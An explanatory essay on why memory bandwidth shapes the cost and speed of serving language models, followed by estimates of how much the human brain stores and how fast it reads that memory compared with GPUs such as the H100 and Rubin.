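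DeepSeek reduced the problem in its V3 model by storing a compressed version of the keys and values, about 60 kilobytes per token. This makes attention take about four times as much arithmetic, which is worthwhile on chips with arithmetic capacity to spare. Erdil estimates that models that do this are often limited by arithmetic rather than memory once a text passes about 10,000 tokens. Most other language models stay limited by memory bandwidth on long texts.

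### Models that use a few weights at a time

Many large models now use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feedforward block consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. With 4-bit weights, a chip serving one user has to read 18.5 gigabytes per token instead of more than 300.

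But different users' tokens go to different experts, so they share fewer reads. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, show that with two users of DeepSeek-R1, each accounts for about 14.5 gigabytes of reading per token. The figure would be 9.25 gigabytes if they shared every weight, but they share the attention weights and hardly any experts.

Larger batches have the same problem. If each token uses one in every s experts and the router spreads tokens evenly, Erdil's formula gives the share of expert weights that a batch of b users needs as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 experts, so s is 32. A batch of 32 users needs 64% of the expert weights, and each weight it reads serves only about 1.6 tokens, compared with 32 in a dense model. Yuan and Long estimate that a dense model with 4-bit weights needs 148 users to fill an H100's arithmetic capacity, and that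 DeepSeek-R1 needs about 4,700. An eight-GPU server has room for the KV caches of only about 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens each, so it cannot hold a batch that large.

Large providers solve this by giving each GPU a few experts and sending it every user's tokens for those experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that this keeps each GPU busy and avoids exchanging partial results within each expert. Tokens still have to move between GPUs, since they may need experts on different GPUs at each layer.

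The measured gains are large. In a test that Yuan and Long cite, one eight-GPU H100 server generated 620 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, or 78 per GPU. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens a second per eight-GPU server on a cluster of 96 H100s, or about 2,800 per GPU. That is 36 times as many, and it uses about a fifth of the chips' 16-bit arithmetic capacity, compared with 0.6% in the single-server test. The tests used different software and settings, so scale does not explain all of the gain. But DeepSeek reports about 1,850 per GPU from its own service on H800s, a version of the H100 for China, and the team behind vLLM, a program for serving models, got 2,200 on the newer H200. The vLLM team also reports that real requests use some experts more than others, so some GPUs sit idle while others work through long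 queues, and vLLM has to balance the load between them.

### Shorter weights and drafted tokens

Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the amount of data a chip has to read. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, so the chip can do four operations per byte, compared with two for 8-bit weights. Using very few bits makes a model's answers worse, which limits how far providers can shrink the weights.

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the chip reads the large model from memory. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. If the large model gives a drafted token the probability P and the small model gave it Q, the program accepts the token with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token in a way that corrects for the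 small model's bias. The finished text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's tokens. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. If the rate is 80% and the small model drafts five tokens at a time, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. The chip also reads the KV cache once per pass instead of once per token.

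Erdil's fuller model, which includes communication between GPUs, gives these estimates for H100s:

| Change | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to 8-bit weights | Llama 3 70B | 83 → 99 | $0.70 → $0.37 | 13 → 7 |
| 8-bit to 4-bit weights | Llama 3 70B | 99 → 122 | $0.37 → $0.23 | 7 → 4 |
| Speculative decoding | Llama 3 70B | 69 → 95 | $0.52 → $0.51 | 8 → 6 |
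| Speculative decoding | Llama 3.1 405B | 35 → 71 | $6.54 → $7.33 | 31 → 23 |

The starting points for Llama 3 70B differ because Erdil gave speed more importance in the rows on shorter weights. Shorter weights mostly save money, because the model fits on fewer GPUs, while speculative decoding mostly increases speed. These results are calculated, but some evidence suggests that providers rely on speculative decoding or something similar. The fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B on NVIDIA chips was faster for its price than is possible in Erdil's model without such a technique, even with 8-bit weights.

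### Why training suffers less

During training, the text already exists, so the model can predict all its tokens at once. Each weight the chip reads from memory is used for every token in the text, and usually for several texts together. With one text of 8,192 tokens and 16-bit weights, the chip does 8,192 operations per byte of weights read, about 28 times what it takes to keep an H100 busy.

Training still moves a lot of data. The computer has to keep the results of every layer until it has traced the errors back through the network, and then it has to update the weights. This strains memory capacity and the links between chips, but reading the weights is a small part of the work. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The model generates those attempts by ordinary decoding, with all its memory limits, although the developer can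 run thousands of them in parallel.

Processing prompts has the same advantage as training, and prices reflect it. Erdil estimates that an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token, which is close to OpenAI's price ratio for GPT-4o. On the 96-GPU cluster, LMSYS measured 52,300 input tokens per second for each eight-GPU server, more than twice the rate for output.

### What slow memory costs in practice

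For a single user, the first effect is slower output. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper by its publisher, the research institute Epoch AI, notes that ten tokens a second was once fast enough because people could not read faster. Models now often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. At 42 tokens a second, the limit for the 20 H100s, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about four minutes.

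Providers now sell speed separately. Anthropic offers a fast mode in its programming assistant, Claude Code. NVIDIA's sales projections for its Vera Rubin rack include two price tiers, $45 and $150, for the same model with the same amount of cached text, so the difference is presumably speed. A provider can give each user more tokens a second by serving fewer people in each batch, but then fewer users share the cost of each memory read.

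Price differences are larger. Yuan and Long calculated the cost of running DeepSeek-R1, assuming the owner writes off the hardware over two years of constant use. An eight-GPU H100 server costs about $350,000, or $21 an hour with electricity. Serving 16 people at 17 tokens a second each, it produces a million tokens for about $21. With 100 people the cost falls to $9.41, but each person gets only six tokens a second. The 96-GPU cluster produces a million tokens for $0.26, about one-eightieth as much as the $21. The $0.26 figure is slightly too low, because the calculation counts all 96 GPUs as writing output when some of them only process prompts.

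The gap is much larger when one person has the server to themselves. Yuan and Long estimate that the server would then use about 0.03% of its arithmetic capacity, which works out to 32 tokens a second and roughly $180 per million tokens, about 700 times the cluster's cost. That is not far from the guess in the 2023 post that an individual might have to pay a thousand times what a large provider would.

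Cheaper hardware narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Yuan and Long recommend a card from the Taiwanese company Skymizer that has far less arithmetic capacity than a GPU and uses ordinary memory instead of HBM. By their figures, a $28,000 server with four of these cards runs DeepSeek-R1 for two people at about 20 tokens a second each, at a cost of $12 per million tokens. Skymizer executives helped them with the prices and specifications, so the figures may be favourable to the company. Even so, the server's tokens cost more than 40 times as much as the cluster's.

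Memory capacity also sets a minimum price for running a model. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 gigabytes even with 4-bit weights, so running it on H100s takes at least a full eight-GPU server. Personal computers with large memories used to offer a way around this, but Apple withdrew the larger-memory versions of its Mac Studio during the 2026 memory shortage, and the largest it now sells has 96 gigabytes.

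These costs favour large providers over individuals, small companies and governments that want to run a model on their own premises, but they give the largest provider much less of an advantage over other large ones. Once a copy of a model has enough users to fill its chips, serving more users requires more copies at the same cost per token. For DeepSeek-R1, Yuan and Long's 4,700 simultaneous users are equivalent to about 680,000 people each using the model for ten minutes a day, which many companies can reach. According to SemiAnalysis, Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, which host models for other businesses, spread experts across many GPUs, as do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

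## How much information can a human brain store?

A human brain could hold about 60 terabytes if all its synapses stored as much as the few that neuroscientists have measured in rats. People probably learn far less than that. Estimates of how much they learn range from about 0.1 to 100 gigabytes, but these rest on rougher evidence.

People often confuse the number of synapses, their storage capacity and the amount of learned information. Capacity is how many bits the synapses could hold, where one bit records a choice between two equally likely options and eight bits make a byte. Learned information is the information stored through experience. For example, a new neural network with 100 billion random weights takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per weight, but it has learned nothing.

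### How many synapses there are

Most estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain lie between 100 trillion (10¹⁴) and a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for the lower end in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He traces the higher figure to a number that the neuroscientist Henry Markram gave in a talk without explaining it, and to a calculation that rounded several numbers up and treated every neuron as a pyramidal cell, a large type found in the cortex that has thousands of synapses. But about four-fifths of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are tiny cells that receive only a few inputs each.

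The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has most of the synapses. It has roughly 20 billion neurons with several thousand synapses each, for a total of 100 trillion or a little more. Scaling up from a tissue sample gives a similar total. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contained about 150 million synapses. At that density, the whole cortex, with a volume of around 500,000 cubic millimetres, would have 75 trillion. This estimate is rough because the sample came from one part of one person's brain, but 100 trillion is a reasonable working figure.

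### How much one synapse can hold

A synapse's strength can vary smoothly, but the information it can store is limited by how many strengths can be reliably told apart. If experience set strengths only roughly, two synapses with the same history would end up with quite different strengths, and nobody could work out the history from the strength. With N distinguishable strengths, a synapse can store at most log₂ N bits, which is one bit for two strengths and four bits for sixteen.

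A direct test of the precision would give two synapses in a living animal exactly the same history and then compare them. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues instead used naturally occurring pairs in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015). Sometimes one axon, the output fibre of a neuron, makes two synapses on the same dendrite, a branch where another neuron receives inputs. Both synapses receive the same impulses and the same cell responds, so their histories should match.

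The group used electron microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct a block of a rat's hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories of facts. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses, 287 of them on complete spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form. Images don't show a synapse's strength, so the group measured the volume of each spine's head, which earlier studies had found to be closely related to strength.

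The block contained ten suitable pairs, and images from two other rats added seven. The two spine heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with a typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. For spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites, it was 0.39, so they were no more alike in size than spines paired at random.

The largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many sizes fit into that range if each varies by 8.3% and neighbouring sizes overlap just enough for an ideal observer to tell them apart 69% of the time:

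N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

In a bell curve, 69% of values lie within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Twenty-six synapse sizes correspond to 4.7 bits per synapse, so 100 trillion synapses hold 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes.

Much of the same group later reanalysed the block with a different method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted the spine heads by volume and grouped the smallest with all those that differed from it by less than a typical pair does. They then started a new group with the smallest head left over, and repeated this until every head was in one of 24 groups. A synapse could store log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, if all the groups were equally common, but 36 of the 288 heads fell into a single group, and this unevenness lowers the average to 4.1 bits. The researchers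 also concluded that their 2015 method tended to overestimate the number of sizes. Adding one very large spine from older images raised the count from 26 to 39 under that method, but only from 24 to 25 under the new one.

The close agreement between 26 and 24 is partly luck. Samavat and colleagues put the typical variation within the ten pairs at 0.12 instead of 0.083, which would reduce the 2015 result to 19 sizes. But they also counted sizes over the block's full 163-fold range of volumes, which raised the number. The number of bits depends on the logarithm of the number of sizes, so 19 sizes still make 4.2 bits.

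In the Salk Institute's press release *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), senior researcher Terrence Sejnowski claimed that the brain can store ten times more information than previously thought. But the new figure is slightly below his group's 2015 figure, and only four or five times the one bit per synapse assumed earlier.

Other synapses seem to store less. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues studied the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that receives signals from the cortex, in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (2018). On one side of each rat's brain they induced long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that follows strong stimulation and is a standard model of learning. They used the other side as a control. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues applied the newer method to the same region in a preprint, *Long-Term Potentiation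 Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* (2024). The last column below shows how much 100 trillion synapses of each kind would hold.

| Study | Part of the rat hippocampus | Bits per synapse | Whole brain at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues, 2015 | CA1 | 4.7 | 59 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues, 2024 | CA1, same block | 4.1–4.6 | 51–57 TB |
| Bromer and colleagues, 2018 | Dentate gyrus, control | 2.7 | 34 TB |
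| Bromer and colleagues, 2018 | Dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after stimulation | 3.7 | 46 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Dentate gyrus, control | 2.0 | 25 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after stimulation | 3.0 | 38 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Dentate gyrus, 2 hours after stimulation | 2.7 | 34 TB |

The capacity of a synapse therefore isn't fixed. It differs between neighbouring regions and changes within half an hour of stimulation.

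Every row comes from overlapping teams working on small samples of one region in rats, whereas most human synapses are in the cortex. Evidence from the cortex is mixed. Bartol and colleagues cite a reconstruction of mouse cortex in which paired spines were also significantly alike in volume. They also cite recordings from the cortex in which paired synapses had similar chances of releasing their chemical signal, but the variation was about ten times what Bartol's team had found from spine sizes. With ten times the variation, their formula gives four sizes, or 2 bits.

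### What the brain can read back

An electron microscope can measure a spine more exactly than a neuron can. Because synapses so often fail to release their signal, a single impulse gives a very poor reading of a synapse's strength. If a synapse releases its signal with probability p, Bartol and colleagues calculate that it takes

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

impulses to average out the chance variation to the precision they measured. For p = 0.1 that is about 1,300 impulses, or 22 minutes at one impulse per second. For p = 0.5 it is about 145. They infer that synapses average their activity over minutes when they set their size, and they accept that one impulse can't read out the 4.7 bits.

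This supports a lower estimate from the discussion under *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*. One commenter estimated about 5 bits for larger synapses but thought the typical synapse probably stores less than 1, because it is too unreliable to be much of a connection. The same commenter had estimated 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) for the whole brain in 2022, but now considered that too high. The spine measurements are evidence against part of this argument, since Bartol and colleagues found that small synapses were as precisely matched as large ones, though a small synapse may hold its strength precisely and still be hard to read.

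Theorists make a similar distinction between what a synapse could store and what a network can retrieve. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* (2014) derives the upper limit for a synapse from its number of possible states, but sets that limit aside because only an ideal observer with direct access to the synapse could reach it. A network has to retrieve the information through impulses, so its capacity can be much lower. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (2008) analyses synapses that have only two strengths and keep learning new patterns. When there are many of them, the information they store grows only with the square root of their number, so four times as many synapses hold twice as much. Real synapses have more than two strengths, so this result isn't an estimate for the brain, but it shows that multiplying the capacity of one synapse by the number of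 synapses can overstate the total.

No general theory connects the strengths of a network's connections to the amount of experience recorded in them. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), a preprint, begins to address this gap for a simple model memory by calculating how much the connections reveal about the patterns the network has stored. The spine studies instead measure how many bits the strengths could carry, regardless of what they represent.

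The 59-terabyte estimate might also be too low. Some neuroscientists think cells store part of what they learn outside their synapses, for example in which genes are active. A brain can also store information in which cells are connected. The 2014 theory paper counts this as log₂ n bits for a synapse with n possible places to grow. With 10,000 possible places, that is about 13 bits, more than the synapse's strength stores, although much of the wiring presumably comes from growth rather than experience.

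### Where the 2.5 petabytes come from

A much larger figure, 2.5 petabytes (2,500 terabytes), appears in many popular accounts of the brain. Participants in the LessWrong discussion traced it to a short answer that Paul Reber, a psychologist at Northwestern University, wrote for Scientific American in 2010. Reber started with about a billion neurons that have a thousand connections each. He reasoned that if each neuron helped store only one memory, the brain would have room for a few gigabytes, but that neurons combine so that each helps store many memories, which raises the capacity exponentially. He put the total at around 2.5 petabytes, which he compared to three million hours of television, but didn't show the calculation.

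Reber's estimate equals 20 quadrillion bits, or 20,000 bits for each of his trillion connections. His neuron count is far too low, however. The same total spread over 100 trillion synapses is 200 bits per synapse, and over a quadrillion synapses it is 20. Both are well above the highest measured value, 4.7 bits.

Counting combinations doesn't close the gap. The number of states a network can be in grows exponentially with its size, but the information it can store is the logarithm of that number. A thousand two-way switches have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings but can store only a thousand bits.

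Another commenter in the thread pointed to the information in which cells connect to which. At 100 trillion synapses, counting this still leaves the total well short of 2.5 petabytes. If each synapse could have formed with any of the brain's 86 billion neurons, which is far more freedom than a real axon has, that choice would add 36 bits. Together with the synapse's strength, this makes 41 bits per synapse, or about 510 terabytes for the brain. Getting near 2.5 petabytes takes both a quadrillion synapses and a generous allowance for wiring.

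It is also hard to see what would fill 2.5 petabytes. One participant observed that a person could store a one-megabyte photograph every second for life without running out. At that rate, the space would last 79 years. Others answered that people can't judge their storage by introspection, because the brain also stores whatever lets them see and walk, which they can't consciously access. This is a fair reply to the claim that memory doesn't feel so large, but it doesn't support the 2.5-petabyte estimate.

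### How much a person has learned

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the information stored in human memory from behaviour instead of anatomy. He used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took memory tests, and calculated how many bits they must have kept to score as they did. They kept around two bits a second. Allowing for forgetting, he estimated that a person stores roughly a billion bits (125 megabytes) over a lifetime, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses.

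Landauer's method measures only the knowledge that shows up in answers to such tests. It would miss most of what a person knows about balancing on a bicycle or recognising a friend's voice. But the skills it misses would have to contain hundreds of thousands of times as much information as the facts and pictures for the total to reach the synapses' capacity.

Byrnes bases his estimate on language models. He judges from brain scans and injuries that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information a language model also contains, such as grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights, which take up 700 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. Byrnes guesses that it would work nearly as well compressed to 100 gigabytes, and that it contains 100 times as much of this information as any person does. So a person stores about a gigabyte of it,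 or roughly 10 billion bits. Multiplying by ten for the whole cortex gives 100 billion bits, or about 12.5 gigabytes.

He checks this estimate in two ways. First, storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would give about the same total, and that rate already seems high to him. Second, if the rest of the cortex held much more information than the language areas, the extra would have to be for hearing, seeing or moving. But existing models for speech recognition, image analysis and robot control do at least a decent job, and he thinks they all compress to under a gigabyte.

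In June 2024 Byrnes added a correction raising his limit because of Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes put the compressed text at about 3 gigabytes, or possibly a good deal more because Peek also remembered things like phone books that are hard to compress. He now claims only that the brain stores at most 100 gigabytes, or about a trillion bits. If the reports about Peek are accurate, the books he memorised come to over 20 times Landauer's total. That would show that a human brain can store more than ordinary people's brains do, though it wouldn't refute an estimate for ordinary people.

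The main objection to Byrnes came from a commenter who said he was essentially assuming his conclusion, because the argument works only if a language model from 2022 already stores everything that human-level language ability requires. How much information that ability requires is the hardest part of the question, and the models of 2022 clearly fell short of people in some ways. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the hardware needed for brain-like AI, made a related criticism. As Byrnes paraphrases it, people are more capable than GPT-3, so it is implausible that they have only a hundredth of its linguistic information.

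Byrnes answers that the human advantage is in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributes to how people learn rather than to a larger store of knowledge. He also asks his critics what the extra hundreds or thousands of gigabytes would contain. Nobody in the exchange gives a convincing list, but one commenter argues that the brain might need spare capacity for reasons other than storing facts.

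The factor of 100 is indeed a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If we remove it and assume that a person knows as much as GPT-3, the total rises to a terabyte. If we also replace GPT-3 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose 1.6 trillion weights take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each, it rises to 8 terabytes. That is still only a seventh of what the synapses could hold at 4.7 bits each. So even if Byrnes's estimate of 12.5 gigabytes is far too low, his conclusion that people use a small part of their synaptic capacity for learned information still holds.

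### Why the brain would have so much to spare

If the brain has learned 100 billion bits, it has a thousand synapses for each one. Byrnes explains that synapses calculate as well as store, so if a thousand calculations need the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses that each reflect it. The clearest example is the visual cortex, which has separate edge detectors for each part of the visual field. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no equally neat explanation for the rest. He attributes some of the difference to innate synapses, but at most a factor of two. Others reply that any circuit built to run efficiently has to be larger than it would need to be just to store its information.

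Spare capacity may also help with learning, though this is speculation. Byrnes's 2024 correction distinguishes the brain's capacity from the useful information stored in it. He suggests that most of the cortex's capacity may go to tracking a huge number of unlikely hypotheses about the world, each with a tiny degree of belief, in case evidence for one of them builds up. The few that a person believes and acts on could fit in a much smaller space. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Landauer had similarly suggested that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because they have far more hardware than the facts require.

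### Brains and current AI models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so a comparison has to use open ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro is among the largest with a published size. At one byte per weight it takes up 1.6 terabytes.

| Estimate for the brain | Size | Bits per synapse, at 100 trillion | Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber's capacity | 2,500 TB | 200 | 1,600 times as large |
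| Capacity at one byte per synapse | 100 TB | 8 | 63 times as large |
| Capacity at 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 TB | 4.7 | 37 times as large |
| Capacity at 2 bits per synapse | 25 TB | 2 | 16 times as large |
| Byrnes's limit on learned information, 2024 | 100 GB | 0.008 | 1/16 |
| Byrnes's limit on learned information, 2023 | 12.5 GB | 0.001 | 1/130 |
| Landauer's learned information | 0.125 GB | 0.00001 | 1/13,000 |

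The 2023 post on memory bandwidth uses the second row, 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, to compare the brain with an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. One byte is nearly twice the highest measured value per synapse, but the brain's total would still be far larger than the H100's at that lower value.

Only the capacity rows can be compared directly with the size of a model's file, which is also a capacity. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights are stored at 4 bits each, close to the 4.7 bits measured for a synapse, the brain's capacity is about 70 times as large. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, so published model sizes have grown about ninefold since then, and they would have to grow another 63-fold to match the brain's number of synapses.

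DeepSeek V4 Pro probably holds more learned information than a person does, though nobody has measured the amount in bits. A model trained on a large part of all published text has processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. If Byrnes is anywhere near right about GPT-3, today's models hold many times more general knowledge than any one person, in a small fraction of the brain's capacity.

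## Does the brain read its memory faster than a computer does?

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts and reads perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much data from memory per watt as an H100 GPU. In total, it probably reads 3 to 30 times as fast as one H100, about as fast as NVIDIA's newest GPU and far more slowly than a rack of them. These speed estimates depend on how often impulses arrive at synapses, which nobody has measured across a whole brain.

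### Estimates of the brain's computation

The most detailed estimate of how much the brain computes comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, though not necessarily the minimum, for a computer to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He compares this to wondering whether you have enough bricks for a bridge when you can study only one existing bridge. The number of bricks in that bridge is enough, but a better design might use fewer.

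He considered four methods:

| Method | What it starts from | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The signals that brain cells send each other | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Programs that do some of the retina's work | 10¹²–10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | Programs that recognise images | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's power and the least energy it takes to erase a bit | At most 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |
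| Communication | How much data the brain moves | Under 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the amount of computation to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes a billion calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. But neural networks that predict the retina's impulses need at least 10,000 times as much arithmetic as Moravec's estimate, which is why the range in the table is so wide. The estimates from the visual cortex depend on guesses about how much of it is busy recognising images and how much larger an image program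 would have to be to match people, and Carlsmith says he pulled one of these numbers "out of thin air".

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. The brain uses 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This caps the FLOP/s required only if each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit. Several of the experts thought this very likely, partly because the brain's parts waste so much energy. A single impulse in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for one bit.

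Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that the task takes more than 10²¹. An H100, released in 2022, does 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so if 10¹⁵ is enough, a single chip can do the arithmetic. However, he assumes that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough, and he warns that a real machine would have to meet those requirements too.

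### Counting synaptic events

The mechanistic method begins with the number of synaptic events per second, which is the number of synapses multiplied by the average neuron's firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10. These recordings probably overestimate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that over 90% of neurons in the cat's visual cortex hardly fire at all.

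Energy use is a better guide to how often neurons fire. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy one impulse uses and how many the human cortex could sustain. His answer was 0.16 impulses per neuron per second, or 0.94 using figures that all understated the energy needed. At 1.8 a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 a second more than the whole body.

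Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 impulses a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. Earlier writers often assumed about 100 impulses a second, which is partly why some of their totals reached 10¹⁷. Byrnes, who argued for the lower number of synapses, narrows the range to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. He thinks the low end is more likely, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and receive few synapses.

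A synaptic event requires about one operation in the simplest model. An impulse either arrives or doesn't, so a computer only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage, without multiplying. But a real synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations to reproduce that curve. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise the curve with few operations or ignore it. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per event to be safe.

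The count also leaves out the computation each neuron does to decide whether to fire. In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million operations a second per neuron for this, which adds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. The highest figures come from a team that trained a neural network to copy a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network was so large that running one for every neuron in the brain would take 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this little weight, because the team was trying to predict the cell's voltage very precisely and a smaller network might do well enough for practical purposes.

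Leaving out learning is a more serious problem for estimating memory speed. An arriving impulse may also change the synapse, so the brain sometimes writes to its memory as well as reading from it. Nobody knows how often this happens or how much information about recent activity each change depends on. Carlsmith names learning as one of the most likely reasons the true figure could exceed his low estimates. He expects other signals to matter less. Many of the chemicals that spread between cells act slowly and on whole groups of neurons, and a neuron may need to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them.

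A computer simulating the brain could also waste work by updating every synapse every millisecond. That would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, nearly all of them at synapses where nothing had happened. Carlsmith counts work only at synapses that receive an impulse, which seems right for measuring the brain but understates the work done by any chip that can't skip the idle synapses.

### From synaptic events to bytes

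If each synaptic event reads one byte, Byrnes's range gives the brain an effective memory bandwidth of 10 to 100 terabytes a second. The table compares this with the bandwidth of an H100, of NVIDIA's newest GPU, and of a rack of 72 of those newest GPUs. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain's memory capacity is 100 terabytes.

| | Brain | H100 | Rubin GPU | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
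| Memory | 100 TB | 80 GB | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Bandwidth | 10–100 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| Operations per second | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 1.26 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bytes per operation | 1, by definition | 0.0017 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Power | 20 W | 700 W | 2,300 W, reported | About 180 kW |
| Bandwidth per watt | 500–5,000 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s | 8.3 GB/s | 7.7 GB/s |
| Operations per second per watt | 0.5–5 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 7 trillion |
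| Time to read all of memory once | 1–10 s | 24 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |

The brain has nearly lost its lead in total bandwidth. Rubin reads about six times as fast as the H100, so the brain reads between half and five times as fast as one Rubin GPU. A full rack reads 14 to 140 times as fast as the brain. Even if the brain handled 10¹⁵ events a second, Carlsmith's highest count, the rack would still be about 40% faster.

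The brain's lead in memory speed per watt has held up much better. Per watt, the brain reads its memory about 100 to 1,000 times faster than the H100 and 60 to 600 times faster than Rubin. This lead is only in memory, and by this count the newest chips do more operations per watt than the brain does.

Attributing the H100's full 700 watts to its memory is slightly unfair, since much of that power goes to arithmetic. Reading a byte from HBM takes roughly 40 to 80 picojoules. The brain uses 0.2 to 2 picojoules per synaptic event, even counting the energy for everything else it does, so a synaptic event takes 20 to 400 times less energy than reading a byte from HBM.

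The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and close to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Most animals could not get enough energy to run a brain like this. The brain also needs the rest of the body to keep it running, much as a GPU needs cooling. In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, an article about the hardware for brain-like AI, one participant estimated that GPUs are 100 times less efficient than the brain but only 10 times less efficient than the whole person. The same participant thought neither figure mattered much, because a worker costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. Electricity is a small part of a GPU's cost too. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 that rents for $2 an hour uses about seven cents' worth of electricity in that hour.

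One byte per event overstates how much the brain reads. Bartol's group estimated that the rat synapses it measured store about 4.7 bits each, and a single impulse conveys much less. If each event conveyed just one bit of the synapse's strength, the brain would read 1.3 to 13 terabytes a second, or 0.4 to 4 times as much as an H100. Per watt, it would read only 13 to 130 times as much. Counting weights instead of bytes is arguably fairer, since developers can also store a chip's weights in fewer bits. An H100 with 4-bit weights reads 6.7 trillion of them a second, and the brain uses 1.5 to 15 times as many synapses in the same time.

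### Reading the whole store

Relative to how much it stores, the brain reads its memory much more slowly than a GPU does. It would take 1 to 10 seconds to use every synapse once, while an H100 can read all of its memory in 24 milliseconds. The brain's figure is just the average time between two impulses at the same synapse, so it doesn't depend on the number of synapses or how many bytes each one stores.

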